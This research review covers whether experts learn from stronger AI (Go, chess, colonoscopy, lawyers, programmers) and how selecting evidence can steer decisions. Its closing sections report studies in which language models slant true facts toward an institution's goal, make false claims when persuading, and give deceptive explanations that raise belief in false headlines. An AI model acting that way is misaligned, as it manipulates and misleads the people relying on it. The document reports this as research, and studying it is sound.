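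## Whether experts learn from AI that is better than they are

Professional board games offer years of evidence on whether people who work with a better AI become better themselves in the long run, which single-session experiments can't show. Archives hold decades of professional games of Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, and programs stronger than any person soon became public. Professionals study with these programs but aren't allowed to use them in official games, so any improvement in those games reflects the players' own ability.

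### Better and more original moves

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, scored 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021, using the first 60 moves of each game. For each move, another superhuman program, KataGo, estimated the player's chance of winning and compared it with the chance after its own preferred move:

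decision quality = 100 − (chance after the AI's move − chance after the player's move)

If a Go player's move gave a 51% chance of winning and KataGo's would have given 54%, the player's decision scores 97, which is 100 minus the difference. Average decision quality had barely changed in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, but it rose sharply after 2016–2017.

The researchers also found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game on record. They counted a game as more original the earlier this novel move came. Originality normally declines because the record of past games grows. After 2016–2017, originality jumped and the novel moves themselves became much better. The table shows average move quality in percentage points, relative to other moves made before superhuman AI.

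| | Before superhuman AI | After | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that after AlphaGo, novel moves contributed more to decision quality than known ones. Novel moves did improve more, but these figures imply that they were still slightly worse on average. Before AlphaGo, professionals' novel moves were usually worse than known ones, and afterwards the gap almost disappeared.

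### Memorised moves or better judgment

The players' improvement does not seem to come only from memorising the AI's moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the moves that matched KataGo's first choice, about 40% of the record, the quality of the rest still rose in a similar way. Quality also rose between moves 21 and 50. By move 21, 99% of games had reached a sequence that no professional had played before, so players could hardly have memorised the best reply to the exact position. Players also responded better when an opponent was the first to depart from the AI's preferred sequence, which would have taken them out of any sequence they had memorised.

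Copying does not seem to explain the rise in originality either. The researchers generated 600,000 moves from games between AIs and added them to the record as if they had come just before AlphaGo, so that a player who copied one of these sequences would no longer count as original. The results hardly changed.

These tests are good evidence that players did not improve by memorising whole sequences, but weaker evidence that they did not memorise smaller patterns. Go players learn standard exchanges for a corner of the board, and an exchange learned from an AI can improve play even when the overall position is new. A move that differs from KataGo's first choice may also have been learned from an AI, because it could be KataGo's second choice or another program's first. Players still need judgment to use a learned pattern in the right place, so the gain probably comes from both memorised patterns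 and better judgment.

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?*, studied the opening in Go. They used the program Leela Zero to score the first 30 moves of 24,973 major games from 2015 to 2019. Before February 2017, when the first superhuman program became public, professionals' moves gave them a chance of winning that was, on average, 2.47 percentage points lower than the program's best move would have. Afterwards this gap was about 0.76 points smaller, a reduction of roughly 30%. The number of errors, defined as moves that lowered the player's chance of winning by at least 10 points, fell by 34%. The largest mistake in each game shrank by 22%.

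Players below the median age of about 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones. Their advantage was greatest in the opening, at 0.20 points per move over the first 30 moves, and fell to 0.05 over the first 180. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have most to learn in the opening because it has so many possible moves, with consequences that are hard to foresee. But positions also recur most often in the opening, so memorisation would produce the same pattern.

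Other evidence also suggests that younger players memorised some specific moves. Compared with older players, they became 3.1 percentage points more likely to play the AI's first choice, but only 1.8 points more likely to play one of its top five. However, many of their moves were probably in the top five already, which left less room for an increase.

Game results suggest that players did more than adopt the style of the AI that does the scoring. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players before the programs became public and 58.5% afterwards. After statistical adjustment, their chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points, and better moves accounted for part of that.

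### Whether seeing the AI's reasoning mattered

When a player enters a position, a modern Go program displays several possible moves, the chance of winning after each, and how the game would probably continue. Choi and colleagues did not test which of these helped, because players got access to all of them at once.

An earlier study, *Human Learning from Artificial Intelligence* (Shin, Kim and Kim, 2021), compared the effects of two events. From March 2016, Go players could study AlphaGo's games, which showed only the moves it played. From October 2017, they could use the open-source Leela Zero, which also showed the alternatives it had analysed, its evaluation of each and the continuation it predicted.

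The researchers scored 1.3 million moves by 357 South Korean professional Go players. After AlphaGo's victory, the gap between the players' moves and the AI's barely narrowed. It narrowed clearly after the release of Leela Zero, but only in each player's first 50 moves. Players doing South Korea's compulsory military service, who had little access to the programs, showed almost no improvement even after Leela Zero came out.

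Shin, Kim and Kim conclude that the players learned from the AI's reasoning, not just from its moves. The timing supports this and roughly fits the results of Choi and colleagues, who estimated an improvement of only about 0.2 points just after February 2017, growing by about 0.12 points every quarter. However, players could only watch AlphaGo's games, whereas they could use Leela Zero to see its reasoning, analyse their own mistakes and practise as often as they liked. Any of these differences could have caused the improvement. The players in military service also had less time to study and could enter at most one tournament a month, so access to AI was not the only difference between the groups.

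AlphaGo's games gave players a series of verdicts, in this report's terms. Leela Zero's "reasoning", by contrast, was a prediction for every option, including the move the player had wanted to make, with no explanation in words of why a move was good. This is close to Miller's proposal that an aid should help people test their own hypotheses, except that Leela Zero also showed which move it rated highest.

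### Chess computers as practice opponents

Early chess computers gave players unlimited practice but, as Choi and colleagues note, showed only a single move and no further information. If players learned from them anyway, seeing an AI's reasoning can't be essential to learning from it.

*Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) found that expert chess players learned from chess computers. These computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but remained almost unobtainable in the Soviet Union until about 1989. The study compared players in the two regions, using data on about 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000. Access to chess computers raised players' Elo ratings, which estimate strength from results, by an average of 11 points. Against a previously equal opponent, that raises a player's expected score from 50% to about 51.6%. The two regions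 followed similar trends before 1977 and again after 1989.

The estimated effect is small partly because the researchers knew only where computers were available, not who used them. Almost all the benefit went to players weaker than the best computer on sale at the time. Players also gained more if they lived in countries with few chess events, which suggests the computers replaced human practice partners who were hard to find.

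The computers were an imperfect replacement for human opponents. Computers do not get tired, so practising against them gives players less experience of exploiting the serious mistakes that tired or distracted people sometimes make. Players with access to computers won more games overall but gained less than other players when an opponent blundered.

### Teaching new ideas to grandmasters

Chess computers mainly helped players who had a lot to learn. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the best players something no human knew. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing against itself.

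The researchers searched for concepts in AlphaZero's internal activity. They took a position, the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered. They then looked for a pattern v that was at least as strong at every step of the preferred line:

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

Here z is a list of numbers describing the program's activity, and the dot product measures how strongly the pattern is present. The researchers kept a pattern only if positions that illustrated it could teach an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero. This test eliminated 97.6% of the patterns. The researchers then discarded 27% of the rest because they fit AlphaZero's games no better than human games.

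Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody named or explained the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
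| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness later made it worthwhile to sacrifice the queen, a move human players are taught to avoid.

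The grandmasters did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two. With only four players and no comparison group, the study shows that such teaching may be possible but doesn't measure how well it works. The grandmasters might have learned only that the answer was usually a strange-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, the concept puzzles worked better than randomly chosen positions. The same comparison with people would show whether the grandmasters had learned the concepts themselves.

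### What makes a stronger AI a good teacher

Players of both games study away from the board, get fast feedback, can't use the AI in competition and have strong reasons to improve. The studies varied only some of these conditions, but they allow a rough comparison of what different programs offered.

| Program | Strength | What players could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone (Go, 2015) | Far below professionals | Practise against it | No improvement found |
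| AlphaGo (Go, 2016) | Above all players | Study its games | Little improvement |
| Leela Zero (Go, 2017) | Above all players | Practise, test any move, see evaluations | Clear improvement |
| Chess computers (from 1977) | Above some players | Practise against them | Improvement mainly among weaker players |

It seems to matter a great deal that the AI is better than the expert, since neither professional Go players nor strong chess players gained much from a weaker program. But that isn't enough, because Go players learned little from AlphaGo's games alone, and participants in Gajos and Mamykina's food experiments learned little from recommendations that were always correct.

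Feedback on a person's own choices is the most plausible missing condition for learning. A professional Go game lasts about 216 moves, and the result doesn't reveal which moves lost it. A program can show at once that a move reduced the chance of winning from 60% to 40%. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player in 2020, said this had made the traditional discussion of mistakes after a game "almost meaningless". Chess computers gave cruder feedback, by exploiting bad moves.

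The ban on AI in competition gives players a reason to learn from its advice. Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, compared the same chess players in ordinary tournaments and in tournaments that allowed AI, and found that using AI made traditional human skills obsolete as a source of competitive advantage. Someone who can consult the program during a game has less to gain from remembering its advice. But none of these studies compared how much people learned with and without a ban, so the ban's effect on learning remains an inference, as do the effects of motivation and of studying away from the decision.

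### What is missing during real decisions

A doctor who receives a recommendation to order a biopsy has few of these advantages. The patient is waiting, so the doctor has little time to explore why another choice would be worse. A biopsy result arrives days later, and if the doctor doesn't order one, a missed cancer may take months to appear and another hospital may find it. The AI will also be available for the next patient, so the doctor can manage without learning anything from this one. If the AI is worse than the doctor on some cases, such as patients with scarred lungs, the doctor could learn to make the same mistakes.

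Hospital training could recreate some of the missing conditions. Doctors could diagnose old scans with known outcomes, then see how the AI rated their answer and the alternatives, and later take a test without the AI. The known outcomes would also reveal the AI's mistakes. The board-game studies suggest this could work, but they don't show how much of the benefit would carry over to medicine, where the evidence is incomplete and the AI's advantage may be smaller. The method is also harder to apply to decisions such as company mergers, which have few comparable cases and no agreed score.

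Learning from the same AI can also make people more alike. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied professional Go from 2003 to 2021 and concluded that AI had advanced knowledge while reducing diversity. If doctors all trained with the same program, each might become more accurate, but they would be more likely to make the same errors, and a colleague's second opinion would be less likely to catch them.

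## Whether routine AI advice wears down skill

Go professionals improved by studying with AI between games they had to play alone. A doctor who receives AI advice on every scan rarely has to read one alone, and may gradually become worse at it. Researchers often call any such decline deskilling, but people can do worse without AI for three reasons. They may have lost a skill they once had, they may never have acquired it because the AI did the work that would have taught them, or they may still have it but put less effort into using it.

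A doctor who has lost a skill needs practice and one who never had it needs training, while one who is trying less may only need a reason to look harder. Studies also have to measure these problems differently. To show that people lost a skill, a study needs participants who had it beforehand, and ideally a similar group who carried on without AI. To show that people failed to acquire a skill, it needs learners with and without AI. Reduced effort shows up in skipped questions or time spent. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the same person can be an expert at one task and a learner at another, like a professional programmer who starts using an unfamiliar tool.

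### Polish doctors on days without AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence that AI had deskilled clinicians. In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The study followed 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. The same doctors then worked with it on some days and without it on others.

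The researchers compared unaided examinations from roughly the three months before the change with those from the three months after it, 1,443 in all. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma or cancer.

| | Examinations | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

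The fall of 6 points in unaided examinations was statistically significant. But lost skill alone can't easily explain the last row, which shows that these doctors found adenomas slightly less often with the AI than they had before it was introduced. In 20 earlier randomised trials, this kind of AI had raised detection by about 8 points on average. The slight drop in the last row could be due to chance. If it was real, either the doctors searched less carefully even when the AI was on, or something else that winter lowered detection in every examination.

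Poland also suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. Among patients in the unaided examinations, the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should lower detection, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. But the adjustment can't correct for unrecorded differences, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients.

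The researchers also had no data on withdrawal time, the time a doctor spends inspecting the bowel while drawing the camera out. Shorter times would have shown that doctors were searching less, either because they were busier or because they had come to depend on the AI.

Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, summarise these objections and add that the study's secondary outcomes did not fall significantly, which they consider hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the average number of adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That drop was proportionally as large as the fall in the detection rate and only narrowly missed significance. Advanced adenomas, which carry a higher risk of cancer, stayed at about 0.06 per examination, but they are so rare that the study could have missed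 a fall of almost half.

Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. If so, they were making less effort, which seems more likely than losing a skill within three months that they had built up over decades.

### Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone

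Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, looked for both gains and losses in skill. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or larger.

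| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped less experienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers accounted for differences between individual doctors, this group performed almost the same after the AI was removed as before it was introduced, so the trial found no lasting gain or loss in skill. Experienced doctors showed no significant change at any stage. Their results make a lasting decline as large as the Polish estimate unlikely, but don't rule out a smaller one.

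The two studies don't necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors no longer had it. People who relax because an AI usually catches what they miss may become careful again when it is gone, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect could be temporary in this way. The Norwegian AI also gave experienced doctors no measurable benefit while it was on. They may have paid it little attention, in which case it was unlikely to weaken their skills.

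The trial can't rule out that AI slowed the less experienced doctors' learning. About 17 months passed between their first and last phases, and no comparable group worked without AI throughout, so nobody knows how much they would otherwise have improved. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that unaided detection did not decline after doctors started using AI, and the title of an editorial about it began *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Similarly, though, doctors may improve over three years for many reasons, and that improvement could hide some harm caused by the AI.

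The evidence from older technologies is also mixed. Margondai and colleagues cite research that found automation leaves airline pilots' manual flying skills largely intact but weakens their ability to diagnose failures and decide what to do next. They also cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, that found calculators improved students' skills.

### Learners who let the AI do the work

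The evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill is stronger because it comes from randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half had access to a GPT-4o-based assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

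The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz than the group without AI and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which was probably how they learned. Finding errors is also the skill a programmer most needs to check an AI's work. The participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as possible, so they had more reason to take shortcuts than someone who expects to use the library for years.

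The researchers used screen recordings to group the AI users by how they had worked. Twelve relied on the assistant to write or repair their code, and their three groups averaged between 24% and 39% on the quiz. Another twelve asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, and their groups averaged between 65% and 86%. The programmers chose these approaches themselves, so those who asked for explanations may already have been better or more motivated learners.

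An experiment by Bastani and colleagues found a similar loss in high-school mathematics. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) reports that students' practice grades rose by 48% when they used an ordinary ChatGPT interface, but their grades in a later exam without AI were 17% lower. The students did not notice that they had learned less, according to *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026).

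The effect was weaker in a logic-puzzle experiment. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) asked 124 people to put six objects in order using five clues. During a 20-minute practice period, some could give up a fraction of a point to have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object. The researchers tested everyone without AI before and after practice, measuring how many objects they placed correctly per minute.

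| Help during practice | Improvement in correct objects per minute |
|---|---|
| None | 1.95 |
| AI at a higher price | 1.66 |
| AI at a lower price | 1.32 |

All three groups improved, so at most the AI slowed their learning. The difference between no AI and cheap AI was significant only under a lenient statistical test. In the final test the groups were equally accurate, but people who had used cheap AI took about 112 seconds per puzzle, while those who had practised without AI took 92.

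People who spent a larger share of the practice period working alone before asking for help improved more, but how often people asked did not predict how much they improved. This fits the argument for making one's own decision first. However, Wu and colleagues did not control how long people waited, and those who waited longer may have differed in other ways.

### Giving up sooner

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, measured effort as well as ability. In three online experiments, people worked on fractions or reading comprehension for 10 to 15 minutes. Some had a GPT-5-based assistant that would give the answer if asked. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem.

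| | People | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. The rule therefore removed weaker participants from the other group but left them in the AI group. The second experiment tested people before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The groups in that experiment did not differ significantly in how often they skipped problems.

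These adults almost certainly didn't forget how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour. Some of the gap may come from missed practice, because people without AI had just worked through a dozen or so similar problems themselves. The rest may come from reduced effort. In each experiment, the difference in skipping was about half as large as the difference in problems solved, so skipping could explain only about half the gap, even if people would have solved every extra problem they skipped. Low effort may also have caused some of the wrong answers.

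Participants received the same pay however many problems they solved, so they lost no money by giving up. A doctor with a patient waiting has much more reason to persist. Liu and colleagues also tested people only right after removing the AI, and the reluctance to work alone might wear off within an hour.

### Whether hints and feedback protect learning

An assistant that gives a hint leaves the person to find the answer, much as an aid that shows only evidence leaves them to reach the verdict. In the second fractions experiment, the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had AI. But people who had the assistant and reported not using it solved 89%, though they had received no help either. They were probably more able or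 more motivated, and the same may be true of those who asked only for hints.

The school experiment by Bastani and colleagues provides better evidence because it tested a version of the AI designed as a tutor, which gave hints. Students who practised with it got higher practice grades and did neither better nor worse in the exam than students who practised without AI, so the hints prevented the loss in exam performance.

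Maier and colleagues tried to protect learning without restricting the assistant. In August 2026 they had 704 people in the UK practise fractions and then take a test alone. The assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only if someone asked for it. After each problem, some participants also received metacognitive feedback, a message meant to help them monitor their own thinking. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for next. Others earned fewer points for a correct answer if they had asked for more help.

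| Practice condition | Problems on which people asked for the full answer | Correct in practice | Correct alone afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | | 68% | 65% |
| AI | 18% | 77% | 62% |
| AI with feedback | 13% | 79% | 67% |
| AI with points for effort | 15% | 74% | 58% |
| AI with both | 10% | 78% | 64% |

Feedback significantly reduced requests for full answers and improved scores on the final test, compared with AI without feedback. The points had no detectable effect on either. But the highest-scoring AI group scored only 2 points higher than people who had practised without AI, and with about 145 people in each group, chance could easily produce that difference.

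The 3-point gap between ordinary AI and no AI could also be chance, so there may have been little harm to prevent. The assistant's default behaviour is a likely reason. Only 39% of people who had it without feedback or points ever asked for a full answer, while most AI users in the second fractions experiment by Liu and colleagues relied on it mainly for answers.

None of these three studies shows that people learned more with AI than by practising alone. In the nutrition experiments, however, people learned more from an explanation without a recommendation than from only being told whether they were right. Maier and colleagues also cite research in which AI tutors built on good teaching methods outperformed classroom lessons, but that research compares one kind of teaching with another. They note that when an assistant refuses to give answers, weaker learners can lose motivation, and anyone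 can get the answer from a less restrictive chatbot.

### Professionals after months of use

People who know their work may learn from answers that would teach a beginner little. Autor and colleagues tested this with patent lawyers, whose job includes describing inventions precisely enough to protect them. According to the newsletter The Signal, the researchers randomly assigned access to an AI tool among 133 lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. Under the plan in the AEA RCT Registry's *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, junior and senior lawyers would draft sections of patents and criticise existing drafts, and two raters would grade the work without knowing who had used AI.

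In a randomised trial of experienced lawyers doing realistic work, those with the tool produced work 0.38 standard deviations better than the comparison group's after 90 days. They showed the opposite of deskilling, since they still did better by 0.32 standard deviations when they then worked without the tool. That difference is enough to put an average lawyer ahead of about 63% of the comparison group.

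Senior lawyers who had used the tool scored 0.45 standard deviations higher when working without it, but junior lawyers showed no average gain. Yao reports that these juniors more often produced either good or poor work than juniors who had never had the tool. The researchers think AI helped some juniors learn faster but did the work that others would have learned from. The groups were small, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but it resembles the split among the programmers learning Trio. A senior lawyer can recognise what is good about an AI's draft and reuse it later, while a junior may be unable to tell a good draft from a bad one.

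Experience may not always be necessary. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised productivity among call-centre staff, especially novices. Yao notes that when the assistant broke down, staff who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. However, speed in routine conversations is easier to pick up from suggested replies than legal judgment is.

Yao looked for longer-term effects among 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, between 2018 and 2025. The data don't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from practice habits such as solving more problems at the first attempt and making fewer quick corrections. After ChatGPT's release, the ratings of users with more of these habits rose slightly less, by about 6% of the average gain. This did not hold for users who had qualified for elite contests that ban AI. Among recent entrants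 to one such contest, those whose habits had shifted most towards the AI pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams, although the evidence was borderline.

Yao's explanation is that qualifying rounds without AI select people who used AI to support their practice and exclude those who used it to replace practice. That is plausible, but good programmers also solve more problems on the first attempt and have less room to improve. The habits may partly reflect ability rather than AI use.

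All these studies follow people who still had work to do, but AI could also prevent juniors from learning by taking away the work they would practice on. Yao cites Beane's research on robotic surgery, where the senior surgeon controls the whole operation from a console and needs less help from trainees. The usual ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees had to find other ways to learn. Similarly, if a senior doctor with an AI no longer asks a junior for a first reading of each scan, the junior loses that practice even if they never use the AI.

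## Whether an adviser that gives only evidence can still steer

An evidence-only aid, such as the one Miller proposes, leaves the verdict to the person, but someone else has chosen the evidence that person sees. If an aid has 40 facts about a patient with a lung nodule and shows six, the choice of those six can affect whether the doctor orders a biopsy, even if all six are true.

### A prosecutor who reports every result

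*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how much an adviser can influence a decision just by choosing what evidence to gather. In the paper's example, a judge considers a wrongful conviction as bad as a wrongful acquittal, so the judge convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The judge and the prosecutor both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor wants a conviction every time, and decides which witnesses to question and which forensic tests to run. The law requires the prosecutor to report the full results truthfully, and the judge knows exactly how the prosecutor designed the investigation.

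Suppose there are 100 defendants. The prosecutor's best design incriminates all 30 guilty people and also 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Then

P(guilty | incriminated) = 30 / (30 + 30) = 50%

which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60.

| Investigation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Reveals the whole truth | 30 | 0 | 100 |
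| Designed by the prosecutor | 60 | 30 | 70 |

The judge is right no more often than with no evidence, which is consistent with the theorem that free information can't hurt a rational person. The prosecutor can't get more convictions, because if the investigation incriminated one more innocent person, those incriminated would be less than 50% likely to be guilty and the judge would acquit everyone.

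The prosecutor influences the judge by choosing what to look for. Letting the prosecutor hide results would not change the outcome, as long as the judge knew which investigation had taken place and could verify whatever the prosecutor reported.

Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that a bare recommendation could achieve the same result. The prosecutor could replace each report with the word "convict" or "acquit", whichever the judge would have chosen after reading it, and the judge would make the same decisions. Leaving out the verdict therefore doesn't reduce the adviser's power over a rational reader who has no other information.

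A judge who didn't know how the prosecutor had designed the investigation could do much worse. If the judge wrongly believed it was thorough, the prosecutor could design it to incriminate everybody. The judge would then convict all 100 defendants even though only 30 were guilty, at least until the number of convictions looked suspicious.

### When readers distrust silence

An older theory reaches almost the opposite conclusion. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied advisers who already know the facts and must tell the truth but may leave things out. They found that if the audience is suspicious enough, leaving things out can completely fail to steer it.

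Suppose a company knows the quality of its product on a scale from 1 to 5, and each score is equally common. If buyers assume that a silent company's product has the average score of 3, companies with a 4 or 5 will reveal their scores. Silence then means a score of 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so companies with a 3 will reveal theirs too. Silence now means a 1 or 2, so companies with a 2 also reveal theirs. Only companies with a 1 stay silent, so buyers know that silence means a score of 1.

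In practice, people are less suspicious of silence than the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) tested the theory with a simple laboratory game in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, and many receivers didn't distrust silence enough unless they got repeated feedback. An earlier version (2015) reports that showing receivers how often senders at each quality level had disclosed their score partly corrected this mistake.

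The theory also requires that readers know which facts exist, that the adviser has them, and which choice the adviser wants them to make. These conditions often fail when the adviser knows far more than the reader. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model has a lower lifetime cost. If that model also breaks down often, a buyer who has never thought about repairs won't notice that the chart leaves them out.

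Even a suspicious reader may be unable to tell why a fact is missing. If an AI summarises 10,000 documents on one page, it must leave out almost everything, so the absence of any particular fact means very little. The AI may have omitted the fact because it was unfavourable or unimportant, or the fact may not have been in the documents. Readers also may not know what aim, if any, the AI's developer or operator has given it.

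*Causal Persuasion* (2026) analyses advisers who use data to disprove a person's mistaken belief about cause and effect, then replace it with a different mistaken one. This works only if the person is unaware of relevant causes.

### Choosing which facts to highlight

Choosing which facts to show affects people's decisions even when the choice isn't meant to mislead them. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) study algorithms that pick a few facts for someone who has no time to read them all. They assume that the algorithm's designer and the reader want the same outcome, and find that the best selection depends on whether readers consider why they are being shown those facts.

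Suppose an aid can show a doctor only one of two unrelated test results, a major one and a minor one. The aid shows the major result when the two agree and the minor result when they differ. A doctor who knows this rule always learns both results, because a positive minor result, for example, means that the major one is negative. A doctor who takes the display at face value sees the minor result half the time and learns nothing about the major one in those cases. This doctor would be better off if the aid always showed the major result, but then the doctor who knows the rule would no longer learn both.

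Guo and Spiess prove that finding the best facts to show readers who ask why those facts were chosen can take too much computation to be practical. They recommend designing for readers who take facts at face value. They simulated such a reader using survey data on 1,521 homes in the Minneapolis area. The simulated reader estimated each home's value and its other features from the facts shown. The reader's error score is 1 when it sees no facts.

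| Facts shown | Same facts for every home | Facts chosen for each home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| All 43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

One well-chosen fact was about as useful as ten standard ones, and ten well-chosen facts were better than all 43. The algorithm could leave out facts from which the reader drew wrong conclusions.

The algorithm could do this because it knew each home's value and other features, and it picked facts that would move the reader's estimates towards them. Its selection therefore conveyed much of what it knew about the value without stating it. A seller who wanted buyers to overestimate the value could use the same method with a higher target. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that an adviser with different aims could mislead people this way, although every fact would be true and checkable. The simulation involved no human readers, and real people may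 respond less predictably to each fact.

### How language models slant true facts

A language model can also change the order and wording of the facts. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) gave 12 model set-ups the same 160 scenarios, each with three facts for a choice and three against. Each model wrote one neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as encouraging people to invest. The instructions for the second summary stated the goal but didn't ask the model to mislead anyone.

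The goal led models to move favourable facts forward and describe the evidence in more favourable terms, but it rarely made them leave out unfavourable facts. Across all pairs of one favourable and one unfavourable fact, the favourable fact came first more often under every model, by 4 to 17 percentage points. Changes in wording were even more consistent. For instance, calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900" keeps the number but makes it seem small. A reader who checked that all six facts were present and correct would usually find nothing wrong. The study measured only the text, so it doesn't show how much these changes would affect anyone's decision.

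Experiments on political persuasion show that facts can move opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK each talked with one of 19 language models. In the treatment groups, the model used one of eight strategies to try to persuade the person to accept a particular position. The most effective strategy, providing many facts and pieces of evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers told the model only to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to people's moral values did worse than that instruction.

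Each additional factual claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The researchers didn't vary the number of claims alone, so other differences between the strategies may explain part of this. The fact-heavy strategy also made models less accurate. With one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this strategy, compared with 78% under the others. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make facts up, it made more false claims and was no more persuasive. Removing every false claim might therefore leave much of the influence in place.

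False explanations can add to the effect of a false verdict. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 1,192 people rated statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after an AI labelled each one true or false. Labelling a false news headline as true raised belief in it by 0.71 points, and a false explanation added another 0.32. Misleading explanations also changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did.

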